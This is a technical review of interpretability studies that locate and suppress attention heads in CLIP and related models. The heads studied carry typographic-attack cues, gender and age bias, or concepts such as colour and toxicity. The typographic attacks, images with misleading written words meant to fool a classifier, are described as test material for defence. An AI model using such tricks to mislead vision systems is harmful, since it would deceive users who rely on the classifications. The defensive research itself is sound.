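The November method learns its directions by training a sparse transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, for each late attention block. The transcoder represents each head's output with a few active features and uses them to predict what the whole block adds to the residual stream. Each feature belongs to a single head, so averaging the features' text attribution scores by head gives a score for each head.

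A second measure computed from the features, the Clarity Score, is the average CLIP similarity between the images that activate a feature most. Images of Siamese cats resemble each other, so a feature for them scores highly, but a feature for writing scores low because its images (product labels, book covers, watermarked photographs) have little else in common. The method suppresses heads that score more than one standard deviation below their layer's average.

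The Clarity Score requires neither labels nor added text, but training the transcoders requires a large set of images, here ImageNet's training set. The score is also unreliable if the images contain only a few different words. CLIP then treats pictures with the same word as similar, so text features look like object features. With five repeated words, the ranking in ViT-H-14 did not correlate with the heads' measured effects.

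### Results on five models

All three studies tested OpenCLIP models on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with misleading words from 100 object categories. The table gives accuracy before and after suppression, with the percentage-point change on ordinary ImageNet-100 images in brackets. The second column applies only to Dyslexify.

| Model | Heads suppressed | Dyslexify | Random directions | Clarity Score |
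|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 8 | 56.3% → 68.3% (+0.6) | 56.3% → 68.7% (−0.6) | 56.4% → 66.1% (−0.4) |
| ViT-L-14 | 29 | 54.4% → 71.0% (−0.2) | 54.6% → 68.9% (−0.2) | 54.6% → 66.2% (−0.3) |
| ViT-H-14 | 24 | 53.1% → 68.3% (−0.3) | 53.4% → 76.2% (−0.9) | 53.4% → 75.2% (−0.5) |
| ViT-g-14 | 29 | 50.0% → 62.0% (−0.7) | 50.3% → 68.8% (−0.5) | 50.2% → 67.2% (−0.8) |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 26 | 61.0% → 72.9% (−0.3) | 61.0% → 75.7% (−0.7) | 60.9% → 74.7% (−3.3) |

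Every method makes every model less likely to classify an image by the written word instead of the object, but none eliminates these errors. Suppression with random directions reduced ViT-L-14's error rate from 39.0% to 21.2% of the images.

Hufe and colleagues give the total number of heads in ViT-L as 288, which would be correct if each layer had 12 heads. Each layer has 16, for a total of 384, so the 29 heads are 7.6% of the total rather than 10.1%. If the search also covered only 12 heads per layer, it missed a quarter of the model's heads.

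For random directions, the only published head counts are for ViT-H-14. The default threshold selects 15 of its heads and gives 76.3% on RTA-100. A looser threshold selects 24 heads and gives almost the same result, while a stricter one selects 4 and gives 66.5%. The November paper doesn't report how many heads were suppressed in the CLIP models.

Text attribution with learned features did no better than with random directions. The learned features gave 67.7% in ViT-L-14 and 75.6% in ViT-H-14, so learning them, the compute-intensive part of the November method, seems to matter mainly for the Clarity Score.

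*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* includes a better random control than the Waterbirds experiment did. For each model, it suppressed 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the set chosen by the Clarity Score. On ImageNet-100 images with added text, the average effect of suppressing random sets ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points of accuracy across models. Suppressing the chosen heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best of the 20 random sets in every model, though only by 0.2 points in ViT-bigG-14. On ordinary images, suppressing random sets lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, much more than suppressing the chosen heads did.

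Dyslexify also worked on WhyLesionCLIP, a medical model based on ViT-L that classifies skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, added labels lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and suppressing the selected heads raised it to 81.4%.

### Does attention become less reliable in deeper models?

The November paper argues that Dyslexify's ranking becomes noisier as models get deeper, because more heads may attend to text without transmitting it. Its results are consistent with this, since its rerun of Dyslexify beat the Clarity Score on three of four test sets in ViT-L-14 but lost on all four in both ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14.

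However, the rerun may understate how well Dyslexify works. On Disentangling, a set of fewer than 200 photographs, the rerun gave 53.9% for ViT-H-14, while Hufe and colleagues reported 72.2% using more data for the search. For ViT-g-14, the November rerun gave 64.4% on the same set, but Liu and colleagues had obtained 75.6% in July. The methods also search differently, so a worse result doesn't show that the attention score caused it. The paper's other evidence consists of heat maps for two images, both from ViT-B-16, the shallowest model.

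A direct test would suppress each head separately and check how well each score predicts the effect. The paper does this for its own scores, and they get worse in the deeper model too:

| Score | Rank correlation with measured effect, ViT-B-16 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Text attribution, learned features | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Text attribution, no transcoder | 0.65 | 0.40 |

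This comparison omits Dyslexify's attention score. The criticism is plausible in principle, since attention is only half of what determines a head's output, but the evidence doesn't show that attention loses more accuracy with depth than attribution does.

### Comparison with TextSpan's letter heads

TextSpan and the 2026 methods were applied to the same OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, so the head numbers should match. TextSpan's clearest candidates for heads that read text are the letter heads L22.H8 and L23.H11. But both of the November paper's examples of text features in this model come from L23.H13. TextSpan's first sentence for that head is "Photo taken in a museum", and two others are about collages, so someone looking for heads that read text would probably skip it.

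The labels make some sense, since museums have signs and collages of magazine clippings contain print. Rerunning TextSpan on images with added words would show whether the ImageNet photographs contained too little writing. The two approaches agree more closely on L22.H6, the animal head, which the November paper uses as an example of a head that responds to objects.

A full comparison isn't possible without the complete lists of suppressed heads. The three studies also don't report the effect of suppressing only L22.H8 and L23.H11, which would show how well suppression works when heads are chosen by their letter labels alone. Dyslexify may also suppress heads in the middle layers, for which TextSpan has no published labels.

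### When the text is the right evidence

The writing on an object often identifies it. Shampoo and conditioner, for example, can come in bottles that differ only in their text. Hufe and colleagues measured how much reading ability CLIP loses under Dyslexify by having it match pictures of words with a list of candidates. With the shorter of two lists, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5% in ViT-L and from 63.5% to 51.3% in ViT-H. Neither 2026 paper measures this loss in CLIP.

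The small changes on ImageNet-100 therefore understate the harm, because recognising its classes rarely requires reading. Dyslexify reduced ViT-L's accuracy more on photographs of aircraft (by 1.7 points), perhaps because aircraft often have names or numbers painted on them. X-rays can carry an "R" that marks the right side of the body, and a model that can't read might miss it.

The November paper also tests a version that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. In ViT-bigG-14, this reduced the accuracy loss on ordinary images from 3.3 points to 0.4, but it also lowered accuracy on RTA-100 from 74.7% to 70.6%. Useful text would also trigger the suppression. The attribution score can't distinguish useful text from misleading text either, since scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B-16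 (a correlation of 0.98).

Blurring the writing in an image can work better than editing the model. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find writing and blurred it before passing the image to CLIP. On ImageNet-100 images with added words, blurring gave 75.1% accuracy with ViT-L, compared with 72.2% for Dyslexify, and 79.6% with ViT-g, compared with 68.8%. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 0.3 points. Blurring takes extra computation for every image but leaves CLIP's ability to read intact. One could also classify both the original and the blurred image, and have a person check those where the answers differ.

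## Finding heads that carry gender and age

In one set of photographs, CLIP classifies 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. Gender is a spurious cue here, like the water behind a landbird. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues audited the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B to find the heads responsible.

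The photographs come from FACET, a benchmark of images of people labelled by occupation, gender and age. The audit uses 25,416 images in 42 occupations, and CLIP picks the right occupation for 64.30% of them. Its predictions differ significantly between men and women in 19 occupations, and between age groups in 7. Only 55 images show people labelled non-binary, too few for the statistical tests.

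### Ranking the heads

For each head and occupation, Yasser and colleagues average the head's contributions over all images of that occupation. They calculate the cosine similarity between this average and the text vectors for the occupation and for six demographic groups: male, female, non-binary, young, middle-aged and older. Each text vector is an average over five phrases, such as "Woman" and "Feminine face".

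A head becomes a candidate if it passes two thresholds for at least one occupation. Its similarity to the best-matching demographic group must exceed its similarity to the next-best group by a set margin, and its similarity to the occupation must not be negligible. These thresholds are meant to find heads that match demographic text better than occupational text, but neither compares those two similarities directly.

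Averaging over an occupation can hide the heads that the audit is meant to find. Suppose a head writes one vector for every man and the opposite vector for every woman. The doctors in FACET are 180 men and 179 women, so the head's average for doctors would be close to zero. The head could stand out in the ranking only for an occupation in which one gender dominates.

The average also includes the part of a head's output that is the same for every image. A head whose constant part is close to the vector for "man" could pass the thresholds, even though mean-ablation leaves that part in place. Subtracting the head's overall average first would avoid this.

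### Demographic terms in the description pool

As a second source of evidence, Yasser and colleagues ran TextSpan on the FACET images. They added the 42 occupations and six demographic groups to a pool of 3,497 general descriptions, making 3,545 texts. A demographic text among a head's first 20 labels explained more of the variation between images than thousands of alternatives did.

The clearest case is L23.H4, which got the labels "A photo of a woman" and "Gender male". The first label was already in the standard pool. With that pool, both L23.H4 and L21.H2 have "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man" among their first five sentences, so someone reading the original lists could have found these two heads without the new terms.

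The ranking selected two more heads for gender, L21.H10 and L22.H14. The standard list for L21.H10 includes toddlers and a teacher, but L22.H14's list starts with "A silver color", so few people would choose that head by hand.

### Ablating the gender heads

The audit measures bias with Cramér's V, the strength of the association between demographic group and predicted occupation, from 0 (none) to 1:

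V = √(χ² / (N · (min(G, K) − 1)))

Here N is the number of images, G the number of groups and K the number of predicted occupations. The χ² statistic measures how far the counts are from those expected if the group made no difference.

As a control, Yasser and colleagues ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers (for gender, two from layer 21 and one each from layers 22 and 23) and repeated this ten times. The Waterbirds experiment had no layer-matched control.

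| Ablation | Accuracy | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: none | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Gender: four selected heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Gender: four random heads | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |
| Age: none | 64.30% | 0.224 |
| Age: three selected heads | 64.50% | 0.222 |
| Age: three random heads | 63.87% ± 0.45 | 0.226 ± 0.001 |

Ablating the four gender heads lowered V by 0.019, or 5%, while ablating random heads left it unchanged. Accuracy rose by 0.42 percentage points, or about 107 images.

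It isn't clear what the overall V measures. The paper describes it as an average over the occupations with significant differences. But the fifth-highest V for gender is only 0.255, so an average over 19 occupations could be at most 0.28, and the paper reports 0.381. The figures for age have the same problem. Perhaps the overall V comes from a single table of all images. In that case, even a perfect classifier would not reach zero if some occupations in FACET have more women than others.

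The results for single occupations are easier to interpret. The next table shows them for doctors.

| Heads ablated | V | Men classified as doctors | Women classified as doctors | Women classified as nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 37.2% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| L23.H4 | 0.237 | 38.3% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| L21.H2 | 0.355 | 36.7% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| L21.H10 | 0.356 | 37.8% | 16.2% | 73.7% |
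| L22.H14 | 0.402 | 36.7% | 13.4% | 78.8% |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

Ablating L23.H4 alone nearly doubled the share of female doctors whom CLIP classified correctly, from 13.4% to 26.3%, and hardly changed the results for men. Ablating L22.H14, the "silver" head, had almost no effect. Yasser and colleagues attribute 87% of the total reduction in V to L23.H4. But such percentages are not exact shares, because the four heads overlap and their separate effects add up to more than their joint effect. With all four heads ablated, CLIP still classified more than half of the female doctors as nurses.

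For craftsmen, the ablation raised CLIP's accuracy from 31.6% to 41.1% for women and lowered it from 41.5% to 38.6% for men. FACET has far more male craftsmen, so these changes amount to about 15 more correct answers for women and 17 fewer for men.

Among the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, accuracy rose in 11, fell in 7 and stayed the same in one. The largest loss was 5.4 points, for nurses. CLIP originally recognised 83.1% of female nurses and 44.9% of male ones, so a female appearance probably helped it classify many nurses correctly. Images of female nurses resemble those of waterbirds on water, where the misleading cue points to the correct class.

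### Choosing thresholds on the test score

Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of the two thresholds. For each one, they ablated every head that passed and measured V and accuracy on the FACET images. They kept the combination with the lowest V among those that didn't reduce accuracy, then reported results on the same images. This is circular, because the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck. The rise in accuracy is also less impressive because the search had already excluded every combination that lowered it.

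They acknowledge the problem and give three reasons why it may not be serious:

- The search chooses thresholds, while the similarity scores that rank the heads don't depend on the ablation results.
- Random heads from the same layers did not lower V.
- The TextSpan labels and the shift of female doctors from "nurse" to "doctor" support the choice of heads, and the search optimised neither.

The first reason is weak because the thresholds determine which heads pass. The second compares the best result of a search with the average of ten sets chosen without a search. Still, luck probably can't explain the gender result. If V varied normally across random sets with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of 2,400 sets would be about 0.007 below the average, while the selected heads lowered V by 0.019. This estimate is rough because the search also tried sets of other sizes. Choosing the thresholds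 on half of the images and measuring V on the other half would have avoided the problem.

The best evidence for L23.H4 comes from a separate 2025 study by Yeo and colleagues, who applied Locate-Then-Correct to synthetic pictures of workers. This method compares the heads behind CLIP's errors with those behind its correct answers. L23.H4 was again the top head for gender in ViT-L-14.

### Weaker results for age

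The three heads selected for age were L21.H5, L22.H4 and L23.H4. Ablating them lowered V by only 0.002. The result is 0.004 better than the average for random heads, but a search over thousands of thresholds could find a difference of about that size by chance.

The ablation also didn't help guards, the occupation with the largest age difference. Before it, CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones. Afterwards, the figure for older guards was unchanged, and V had risen from 0.238 to 0.247. But FACET has only 29 older guards in this test, of whom CLIP recognised 13, so a single image changes the result by 3.4 points.

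Yasser and colleagues give two possible explanations: information about age may be spread over many heads, so that removing three makes little difference, or their ranking may be bad at finding age heads. They prefer the first explanation in their abstract but leave the question open in their discussion. The ranking could well be the problem, because it requires one age group to match clearly better than the next, and phrases such as "Mature adult" and "Senior" are close in meaning.

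An and colleagues had more success with age using a sparse autoencoder on the output of the last layer of CLIP's ViT-B-16. In their face-search test, the skew across age groups was 72.7 when they switched off features associated with age, compared with 90.1 when they switched off random features. For gender, the skew was almost the same with the selected features (10.5) as with random ones (10.6).

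This shows that one can find and remove information about age in the final layer's output. It doesn't rule out the first explanation, though, because many heads could each contribute a little to the same feature. The intervention also reduced accuracy on an easy ten-class image test from 99.5% to 59.1% when the autoencoder's output fully replaced the original. A milder version kept accuracy at 97.5% and still lowered the age skew to 83.2, compared with 95.8 for random features.

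### Why ablation is not a remedy

Yasser and colleagues use ablation to test whether a head carries demographic information that affects predictions. They don't recommend ablation for making CLIP fair. Removing the information moves errors from one group or occupation to another, as in the results for nurses, and could leave the model biased in the opposite direction.

Ablating a head also removes everything else it contributes. L23.H4 was selected for both gender and age, and ablating it reduced gender bias among doctors but slightly increased age bias among guards. Its standard labels include "Playful siblings" and "Image with three people", so ablating it might also make a photo search worse at finding groups.

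*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (2026) uses labelled inputs to identify heads that carry demographic information, then sets their output for the class token to zero or replaces it with a demographic prototype. It reports more encouraging results, with much less gender and ethnicity bias and no loss of performance. But overall performance can hide losses for particular groups. In the FACET audit, overall accuracy rose even though accuracy on nurses fell.

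A part of a model that strongly affects a biased answer may still be a poor place to intervene. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. For six layers, they measured how much the answer changed when they replaced the layer's activations with those from a prompt naming the other gender. They then weakened each layer's MLP weights and measured the change in a bias score. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.33, which is hard to distinguish from zero with six layers. The layer with the second-largest effect on the answer had almost no effect on the bias score.

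### Hand-labelled and automatic selection

Yeo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing gender heads on GenderBias-VL, a set of generated images showing both men and women in each of 177 occupations. They used 25 occupations to select heads and the other 152 for testing. Each occupation has an alternative, which is a related occupation with more workers of the other gender, such as "flight attendant" for "pilot".

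The table gives the average difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for the ten occupations where the unaltered model had the largest differences, and the second is for all occupations.

| Intervention | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 / 16.3 | 54.7 / 12.9 | 67.7 / 15.2 |
| Ablating hand-labelled heads | 42.2 / 11.0 | 42.7 / 10.2 | 57.8 / 12.7 |
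| Ablating automatically selected heads | 43.9 / 10.9 | 43.7 / 10.7 | 59.5 / 12.4 |
| Automatic ablation and strengthening | 10.0 / 9.4 | 18.0 / 9.8 | 27.4 / 10.1 |
| Ablation and strengthening of random heads | 30.5 / 12.2 | 35.3 / 14.6 | 33.4 / 15.0 |

Ablation works about equally well with either selection method and reduces the difference over all occupations by 2 to 5 points. Strengthening the heads that recognise occupations helps further, especially for the ten worst occupations.

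The figures for the worst ten exaggerate the benefit. Yeo and colleagues picked these occupations because the unaltered model did badly on them, so almost any change is likely to shrink the differences. Ablating random heads shrank them more than either kind of targeted ablation did. Over all occupations, ablating random heads made the difference larger in ViT-L-14. A difference can also shrink because accuracy falls for both genders, and the comparison doesn't include accuracy.

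Yeo and colleagues then ablated the same heads and searched 10,954 cropped faces from FairFace, a dataset of face images labelled by gender, age and race. Their query was "A photo of a [concept] person", filled in with ten words such as "evil", "smart" and "criminal". They measured the gender skew of the top 1,000 results as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger gender's share to one half, averaged over the words, so a score of 0 means an equal split.

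| Intervention | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 30.1 | 13.3 |
| Ablating hand-labelled heads | 16.8 | 26.2 | 13.9 |
| Ablating automatically selected heads | 16.8 | 26.2 | 12.0 |
| Ortho-Cali (changes the text vectors) | 23.8 | 21.4 | 17.8 |

In ViT-B-16, the fall from 31.3 to 16.8 means the larger gender's share fell from about 68% to 59%. In ViT-L-14, that share fell only from about 68% to 65%, and Ortho-Cali did better. ViT-H-14 started with much less skew, and ablating the hand-labelled heads made the skew slightly worse.

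The two selection methods have identical scores in ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14, which suggests that they chose the same heads. But their results on GenderBias-VL differ by one or two points in the worst ten occupations. Either one method selected an extra head that doesn't matter for cropped faces, or the two ablations differed in some other detail, such as the images used for the averages.

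## Applying the procedure to other models

Gandelsman and colleagues' procedure relies on two properties of CLIP's vision transformers: each attention block's output is a sum of contributions from its heads, and these contributions lie in a space that also contains text embeddings. Other models often lack one of these properties, so researchers have looked for ways to replace the missing one.

| Model | Sum of contributions | Words for the contributions |
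|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained without text | Available, but the formula depends on the architecture | A learned map into CLIP's joint space |
| CLIP with a ResNet image encoder | Only for the end of the network | The joint space itself |
| Model that generates text | Available | The vectors that score possible output words |

### Vision transformers trained without text

In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi compare CLIP with five models that have no text encoder. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT learned to classify labelled ImageNet images, while DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. Swin and MaxViT restrict attention to parts of the image and merge patches between layers, so the formula for CLIP's head contributions doesn't apply to them.

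The first step, RepDecompose, automatically breaks the final image representation into a sum of contributions from parts of the model. It starts from that representation and works backwards through the software's record of how the model computed it. It applies each linear operation, such as multiplication by a matrix, to each piece separately, and stops when it reaches a non-linear operation, taking the value there as given. Balasubramanian and colleagues separate only the heads and MLP blocks of the last layers, which gives 65 components for DeiT and both DINO models, 134 for Swin and 156 for MaxViT. They combine everything else into one remainder.

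The second step, CompAlign, learns a linear map fᵢ for each component's contribution cᵢ. Training uses ImageNet images without labels and minimises

1 − cos(Σ fᵢ(cᵢ), CLIP's image vector) + λ Σ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

The first part makes the mapped contributions add up to a vector that points in the same direction as CLIP's. The second keeps each map close to a rotation or reflection, which leaves lengths unchanged. Suppose a head's output has a standard deviation of 3 along a shape direction and 1 along a texture direction. A map that stretched the texture direction fourfold would lead TextSpan to pick texture first, although the head's output varies mostly with shape.

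DeiT's labels can be checked because its classifier has a vector for every ImageNet class in DeiT's own space. TextSpan can use these vectors to pick ten class names per component without CLIP. After the mapping to CLIP's space, an average of 18.5% of the names were the same, compared with 15.5% without the second part of the formula and 8% with one map for all components. Ten names drawn at random from 1,000 would match 1% of the time, so the map preserves some information, but most of the names change. Exact matching is a strict test, since it counts near-synonyms as failures.

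### Scoring components

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that several components often encode the same property and that one component can encode several. They therefore rank components by their relevance to a property instead of giving each one a name. The user describes the property with a few examples, such as "sea", "beach", "forest" and "city" for location. The score is

average over directions b of corr(c · b, z · b)

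where c is a component's mapped contribution, z is the sum of all mapped contributions, and the directions b are the examples' text vectors, made perpendicular to each other. The correlation runs across images. It ignores size, so a component that adds very little to the representation can still score highly.

To check the score, they also ranked the components by how closely each one's similarity to the example words followed CLIP's similarity to those words. The average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.68 in DeiT to 0.85 in MaxViT. Both rankings depend on the same mapped contributions, so the correlation shows that the score is consistent but not that the mapping is right.

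Maiorca tested the score more directly on models that do have a text encoder. He used the class names of each task to select 5% of the heads and removed everything else. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L, the selected heads averaged 73% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 70% for the full model and 33% for random heads. In BLIP, another model trained on images and text, the figures were 60%, 59% and 28%. But ranking heads by their correlation with the whole output, without any words, gave 71% and 58%, so the words added only about two percentage points.

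The score can also be used to select heads for image search. For a handbag with a leopard print, the components for "pattern" retrieved leopards, while those for "fabric" retrieved bags made of similar glossy material. The search compares contributions in the model's own space, so the mapping to CLIP can't have created this specialisation. However, the researchers adjusted the number of components for each image.

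### Waterbirds without CLIP

For Waterbirds, Balasubramanian and colleagues selected the ten components with the highest scores for location relative to their scores for birds, then mean-ablated them using dataset averages. They rebuilt the images with backgrounds that contain no birds. The table gives accuracy before and after ablation.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
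|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B-16 | 92.0% → 81.4% | 50.7% → 74.6% | 53.4% → 74.4% | 94.8% → 85.7% |
| DeiT | 98.5% → 97.1% | 73.3% → 81.5% | 78.7% → 88.6% | 99.1% → 98.0% |
| DINO | 98.5% → 94.4% | 80.0% → 91.1% | 83.2% → 94.3% | 98.2% → 95.6% |
| DINOv2 | 99.4% → 98.9% | 96.7% → 98.1% | 97.1% → 97.8% | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| Swin | 98.9% → 98.9% | 83.4% → 87.1% | 89.3% → 92.3% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| MaxViT | 95.9% → 94.2% | 79.6% → 81.4% | 77.7% → 83.2% | 97.0% → 96.1% |

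After the ablation, accuracy rose in every model for both groups in which bird and background conflict. CLIP gained most, improving by 23.7 points in the worst group. Before the ablation, the background changed CLIP's accuracy by 41 points for both kinds of bird. Afterwards, it made a difference of 7 points for waterbirds and 11 for landbirds. CLIP also lost about 10 points in each of the two groups in which bird and background match, more than the same architecture lost in the original experiment with hand-labelled heads.

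The other five models are so much more accurate than zero-shot CLIP that they probably used a classifier trained on labelled birds. That would make comparisons between rows unreliable. The experiment also has no control with random components, so it's unclear how much of each gain depends on the score.

### Choosing heads by attention alone

Researchers can also look for spurious heads without using words. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched for heads that attend to the annotations in the corners of chest X-rays, which can identify the hospital instead of the disease. In a ViT-B-16 trained on ImageNet, they found one head that attended more than twice as strongly to the top-left corner as to the centre on 123 of 200 X-rays. When they painted over the annotation with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on those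 123 images and hardly changed on the others.

They then ablated this head in a vision transformer fine-tuned to diagnose X-rays. Predictions changed for 4.9% of the 123 images where the head attended to the corner and 5.2% of the rest. Ablating two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%, so the effect was still not specific to the 123 images.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information. They may be right, but the classifier might not use the annotations. The two extra heads may also be irrelevant, because they were selected for having narrow attention, not for attending to annotations. A useful first step would be to remove the annotations from the images and see whether the diagnoses change.

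### ResNet versions of CLIP

Each block in a ResNet also adds its output to a running sum, but the network sets negative values in the sum to zero after every addition. How much of an early block's contribution remains therefore depends on later contributions, so the image vector is not a sum over layers. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman decompose only the end of the network, where a single attention layer, called attention pooling, turns the final grid of activations into the image vector.

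This layer has 48 heads in RN50x16, the main model they study. They argue that 48 heads are too few for all the concepts CLIP has learned, so each head has to encode many of them. For one head, TextSpan's top words were "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery". But the number of heads probably doesn't fully explain this, because ViT-B-16 also has 48 heads in its last four layers combined.

Bu and Gandelsman therefore divide each head's contribution further, by the neuron it comes from. The contribution of neuron n through head h is

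r(n, h) = Σᵢ α(i, h) · p(i, n) · w(n, h)

Here α is the attention weight for position i, p is the neuron's activation there, and w is the neuron's row of the head's value-output matrix. This is like a second-order effect with only one attention layer left, except that the heads stay separate.

Using one direction per neuron-head pair preserves the full ImageNet accuracy of 70.7%. This follows from the formula, because the vector w is the same for every image and only its coefficient varies. A whole neuron combines the vectors of 48 heads, so one direction per neuron gives only 66.9% accuracy, and four give 70.0%.

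The fixed direction also limits what a text label can show. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and the images with its largest contributions through head 21 show butterfly-themed clothing. But the top words for this neuron-head pair are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", none of which refers to clothing. The preference for clothing comes from where the head attends, which changes the size of the contribution but not its direction. Bu and Gandelsman had ChatGPT compare the images to find such narrower concepts.

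A minority of pairs does most of the work. Mean-ablating the least important 80% lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. The paper describes two uses for the pairs:

- **Segmentation.** For each class name, the method selects the 20,000 pairs with the most similar directions, multiplies each neuron's activation map by the head's heat map, and adds up the results. On PASCAL Context, a dataset with many classes, this gave an mIoU of 26.2, compared with 24.7 for head maps alone and 22.8 for MaskCLIP, an earlier method. A method for CLIP's vision transformers reached 40.1. Using only the 100 best-matching pairs gave 20.0, so the directions closest to a class name leave out much of the useful information.
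- **Monitoring a dataset.** In a collection of car photographs, the contributions of five pairs per concept followed changes between model years. The average correlation with the true labels was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". These are the only two concepts with reported correlations.

### Models that generate text

Text-generating transformers have a residual stream, so researchers can isolate what each head adds to it. *Head Pursuit* takes its words from the matrix that scores possible outputs. Basile and colleagues rank heads by how much of their variance the words for a concept explain, then multiply the top heads' outputs by −1 to suppress the concept or by 5 to strengthen it. Later layers receive the altered outputs. Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than ablating it, because the head then pushes the model away from the concept.

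The test used captions from LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which combines an image encoder with a language model. The table shows the effect of editing 16 heads, about 1.6% of those in the language model. All figures are percentages of the unaltered model's result, and caption quality measures agreement with captions written by people.

| Concept | Concept words, heads reversed | Concept words, random heads reversed | Caption quality, heads reversed | Concept words, heads strengthened | Caption quality, heads strengthened |
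|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 18% | 115% | 91% | 139% | 92% |
| Sentiments | 10% | 132% | 98% | 497% | 90% |
| Quantity | 10% | 103% | 83% | 150% | 93% |

The random figures are medians over ten sets, each with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set but none of its heads. This control leaves little doubt that the selection matters. But suppressing quantity also removes correct information. For example, "Two men holding a large check" became "Man holding a check".

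The method also reduced toxic text from Mistral-7B. Reversing 32 heads, about 3% of the total, lowered the number of toxic responses to 66% of the original level on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Reversing random heads gave 113% and 95%. A simpler method, selecting heads by their average score for toxic words, gave 71% and 68%.

Basile and colleagues used the names of the ten digits to select 32 heads of LLaVA-NeXT-13B. Reversing these heads lowered accuracy on classifying handwritten digits to 0%, while reversing random heads had no effect. Guessing would give about 10%, so the reversal did more than remove knowledge. The model must be avoiding the correct word or failing to give a valid answer, and it may still recognise the digit.

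The results were less consistent in other models. In Gemma3-12B, reversing eight colour heads reduced colour words to 33% of the original level, but reversing 32 left them at 106%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reversing eight heads reduced colour words to 14%. Reversing 32 reduced them to 44%, close to the 51% for random heads, which also ruined the captions. Both models have fewer heads than LLaVA, so editing 32 changes a larger share of them.

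*Counting Circuits* (2026) uses the same output matrix in a tool called HeadLens, which sets the other heads in a layer to zero and converts the remaining head's output into probabilities for possible words. HeadLens describes a head's output for one input, while *Head Pursuit* looks for words that account for a head's outputs across many inputs.

### Which parts carry over

The exact sum transfers to other models better than the text labels do, although in ResNets it covers only the end of the network. The learned map changes most of DeiT's labels, and a language model's output matrix can't be used to produce full-sentence labels such as "Photo taken in Paris, France".

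The assumption that components have distinct roles is the least reliable part of applying the procedure to other models. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that individual components of Swin and MaxViT don't respond strongly to any property, although groups of them do. They also ablated layers one after another, starting from the last. Accuracy on ImageNet quickly fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, but the four models trained on ImageNet reached zero only after losing more than half their layers. MaxViT's accuracy barely changed when it lost its last four layers, so its layers probably supply much of the same information as each other.

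Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, also found little specialisation among the heads of a ViT-B. The heads' contributions to the model's top prediction were only slightly more uneven than those of random groups of hidden dimensions. This doesn't rule out distinct roles, because a colour head and a shape head could contribute equally to the same prediction.

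The interventions also have different goals. The one on Waterbirds succeeds if the model classifies more birds correctly without the background cue. *Head Pursuit* mostly measures whether a concept becomes rarer or more common in the output, so its results don't show whether the same edits would correct errors caused by a spurious cue.
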